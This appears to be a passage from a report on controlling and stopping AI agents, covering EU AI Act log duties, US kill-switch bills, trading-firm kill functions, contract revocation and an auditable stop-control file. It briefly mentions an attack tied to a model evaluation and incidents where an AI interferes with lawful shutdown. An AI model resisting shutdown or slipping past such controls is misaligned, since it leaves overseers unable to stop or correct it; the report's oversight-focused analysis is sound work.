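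If the agent runs on a vendor's machines, the customer may not control the logs. The provider must itself keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but the customer should secure access to them in the contract. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

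### Three US bills

None of the three main US bills on stopping AI systems appears to have become law by December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. As of November 26, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends.

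The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would bind few companies. It would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The invented company does not offer its agent to others, so the bill would not cover it. A large software vendor that builds someone else's model into its products could meet the definition. The Department of Homeland Security would review the definitions every year and could change them.

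Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.

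After such an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, rather than rely on the company's confirmation. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

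All the required capabilities act on the model or on access to it, so they would not stop a script that a customer's agent has already started.

The bill's main effect on customers could be a sudden loss of service. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to decide. The order would remain in force during the appeal, so even if the appeal succeeded, the invented company could be without its model for a week and have to process about 1,000 invoices another way.

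The bill might also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began during an evaluation of an unreleased model, while the bill covers technology offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before the disclosure, which may explain why the text doesn't fit the case well.

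The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to the needs of a company that uses agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, propose that NIST write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would help organisations to:

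- keep a continuous inventory of the agents in their systems
- verify who built and operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word
- monitor agents for data theft and for behaviour outside their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Other companies could treat the standards as guidance. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell services connected to internet domain names. Infoblox praises the bill for promoting agent-discovery methods that build on the domain name system, so it could benefit commercially if NIST chose that approach.

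Sources disagree about whether and when this bill was introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the two representatives were introducing it on September 3, while Gottheimer's office gives September 9 and ITPro gives September 15. But on September 16, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills announced but not formally introduced. A company should check the congressional record for a bill number before treating the bill as pending.

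The AI Emergency Button Act is a Senate bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, who says anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US should have to give it a kill switch. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

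Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy thought that would delay action further. Paul's concern is reasonable if the law does not define an advanced model precisely. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act are one way to address it, but they also exclude most companies that use agents. On September 24, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill, also called the AI Emergency Button Act.

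### Official guidance

Two recent official documents are guidance rather than law. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which concerns organisations that adopt agents in their work. In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for incident readiness in AI training and evaluation. Mainly developers train and evaluate AI, so the first document is more relevant to the invented company.

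A contract can make guidance binding. If a customer's contract required the invented company to follow the agencies' document, an auditor could check whether the company had complied. The company should therefore record which version it agreed to follow.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU law already requires investment firms that use algorithms to trade to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

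A trading firm's kill function differs from most kill switches for agents mainly because it acts on orders the firm has already sent. Blocking the invoice agent's credentials does not affect orders already sent, but the invented company could ask its bank for a way to cancel all waiting orders that carry the agent's run identifiers. It couldn't cancel executed payments, just as a trading firm's kill function can't undo completed trades.

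The regulation surrounds the kill function with other controls, several of which a company could adapt.

| Requirement for trading firms | Possible version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff can use the kill function or have direct contact at all times with someone who can | A named person can order a stop whenever the agent can make payments |
| The system switches off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on | The gateway blocks payments after ten in ten minutes until a manager restores them |
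| Real-time alerts appear within five seconds of the event | The payment application sends each new order to the checker immediately |
| The firm compares its own trading logs with records from venues, brokers and other outside parties | The checker compares traces with the bank's records |
| An annual review includes a test with twice the highest message volume of the past six months | The company repeats the heavy-load drill every year at twice its recent peak |

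As part of the annual review, the firm's risk control staff also write a validation report. Internal auditors check it, if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. A company could use the same procedure for its kill switch, so that the people who built the switch do not also decide whether it works.

The trading precedent shows that a legal duty can define a kill function precisely, but not that every firm's function works. Trading is also an easier case, because orders have standard formats and go to a limited number of venues that can cancel them. An agent in a company may send emails and change records in systems that have no cancel command.

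### Making revocation count in contract

A company may still be legally bound by what its agent does after a technical stop. Suppose the company withdraws the agent's authority at 10:00, but a copy on a vendor's server accepts a supplier's new price at 10:05. In many legal systems, a business can be bound by a human representative who still appears to have authority. A supplier who didn't know about the stop might argue that the same rule applies to the agent.

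Blycha and colleagues propose a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would connect each agent to an identified person or company legally responsible for it. A digital legal document, such as a contract that software can read, would define the agent's authority, and software would check the agent's actions against it as they happen. To stop an agent, the responsible company would revoke the agent's authority, a step they call the legal kill switch.

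In the example, the supplier's software could check the registry at 10:05 and find that the agent no longer had authority to agree to a price. The check would help only if the registry were up to date and the supplier had agreed to use it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the problem of participants outside the framework. They also list the system's legal basis, security and practical testing among the open questions, so AULA is still a proposal that a company can't yet rely on.

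A simpler contract clause can already provide a partial solution. The invented company could agree with its suppliers that the agent may confirm payments but not accept new prices, and that any authority it has ends when the company sends notice to a particular address. The clause would not bind suppliers that had not agreed to it, and the parties could still disagree about when the notice arrived.

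### A file that an auditor can test

A company should keep its records on checking and stopping each agent in one file. An auditor must be able to verify every item against a source outside the file, because a well-written policy is not evidence that anyone followed it.

| Item | How an auditor can test it | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry, with the reason each agent is or is not high-risk | Look for agents in the payment application and supplier bills that are missing from the registry | AI Act, rules on high-risk systems |
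| Specifications, with dates and approvals | Pick a debit on the bank statement and check that its specification is older than the payment order | The company's own payment rules; for high-risk agents, monitoring under Article 26(5) |
| Evidence of effects, with its source and storage period | Get a statement directly from the bank and compare it with the copy in the file | Articles 12 and 26(6) on logs; audit standards on reliable evidence |
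| Mismatches and how the company resolved them | Take returned payments from the bank's records and look for each one in the list | Article 26(5), including the duties to inform others and suspend use |
| Authority list, with deputies and training records | Ask a deputy on duty to stop a test agent | Article 26(2) on oversight staff |
| Drill results, with the original logs | Recalculate the stop time from the systems of record | Article 14 on stopping in a safe state |
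| Retests after repairs and changes | Pick a recent change to the network or harness and look for the test that followed | Continued compliance with Article 14; the annual review in trading is a useful model |

The references to the AI Act apply only to high-risk agents, and Articles 12 and 14 bind the provider. For the invoice agent, the company would keep the file mainly for its own payment controls and its financial auditors. The file would also save work if the agent later took on a high-risk task.

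In the earlier drill, the administrators' screen showed a stop after 8 seconds, but the true stop time was 4 minutes 10 seconds. If the file gives the stop time as 8 seconds, it is wrong even though it matches the screen. The auditor should then check whether the company closed the route around the gateway, and ask for the results of the retest that confirmed the repair.

The auditor should also be suspicious of a file that lists no problems. The invented agent makes about 50,000 runs a year, and banks will return at least some of its payments for ordinary reasons such as closed accounts. If the list of mismatches is empty, the checker may not be working or staff may not be recording what it finds. The auditor can find out which by planting an error in the test copy and following it from the first alert to the entry in the file.
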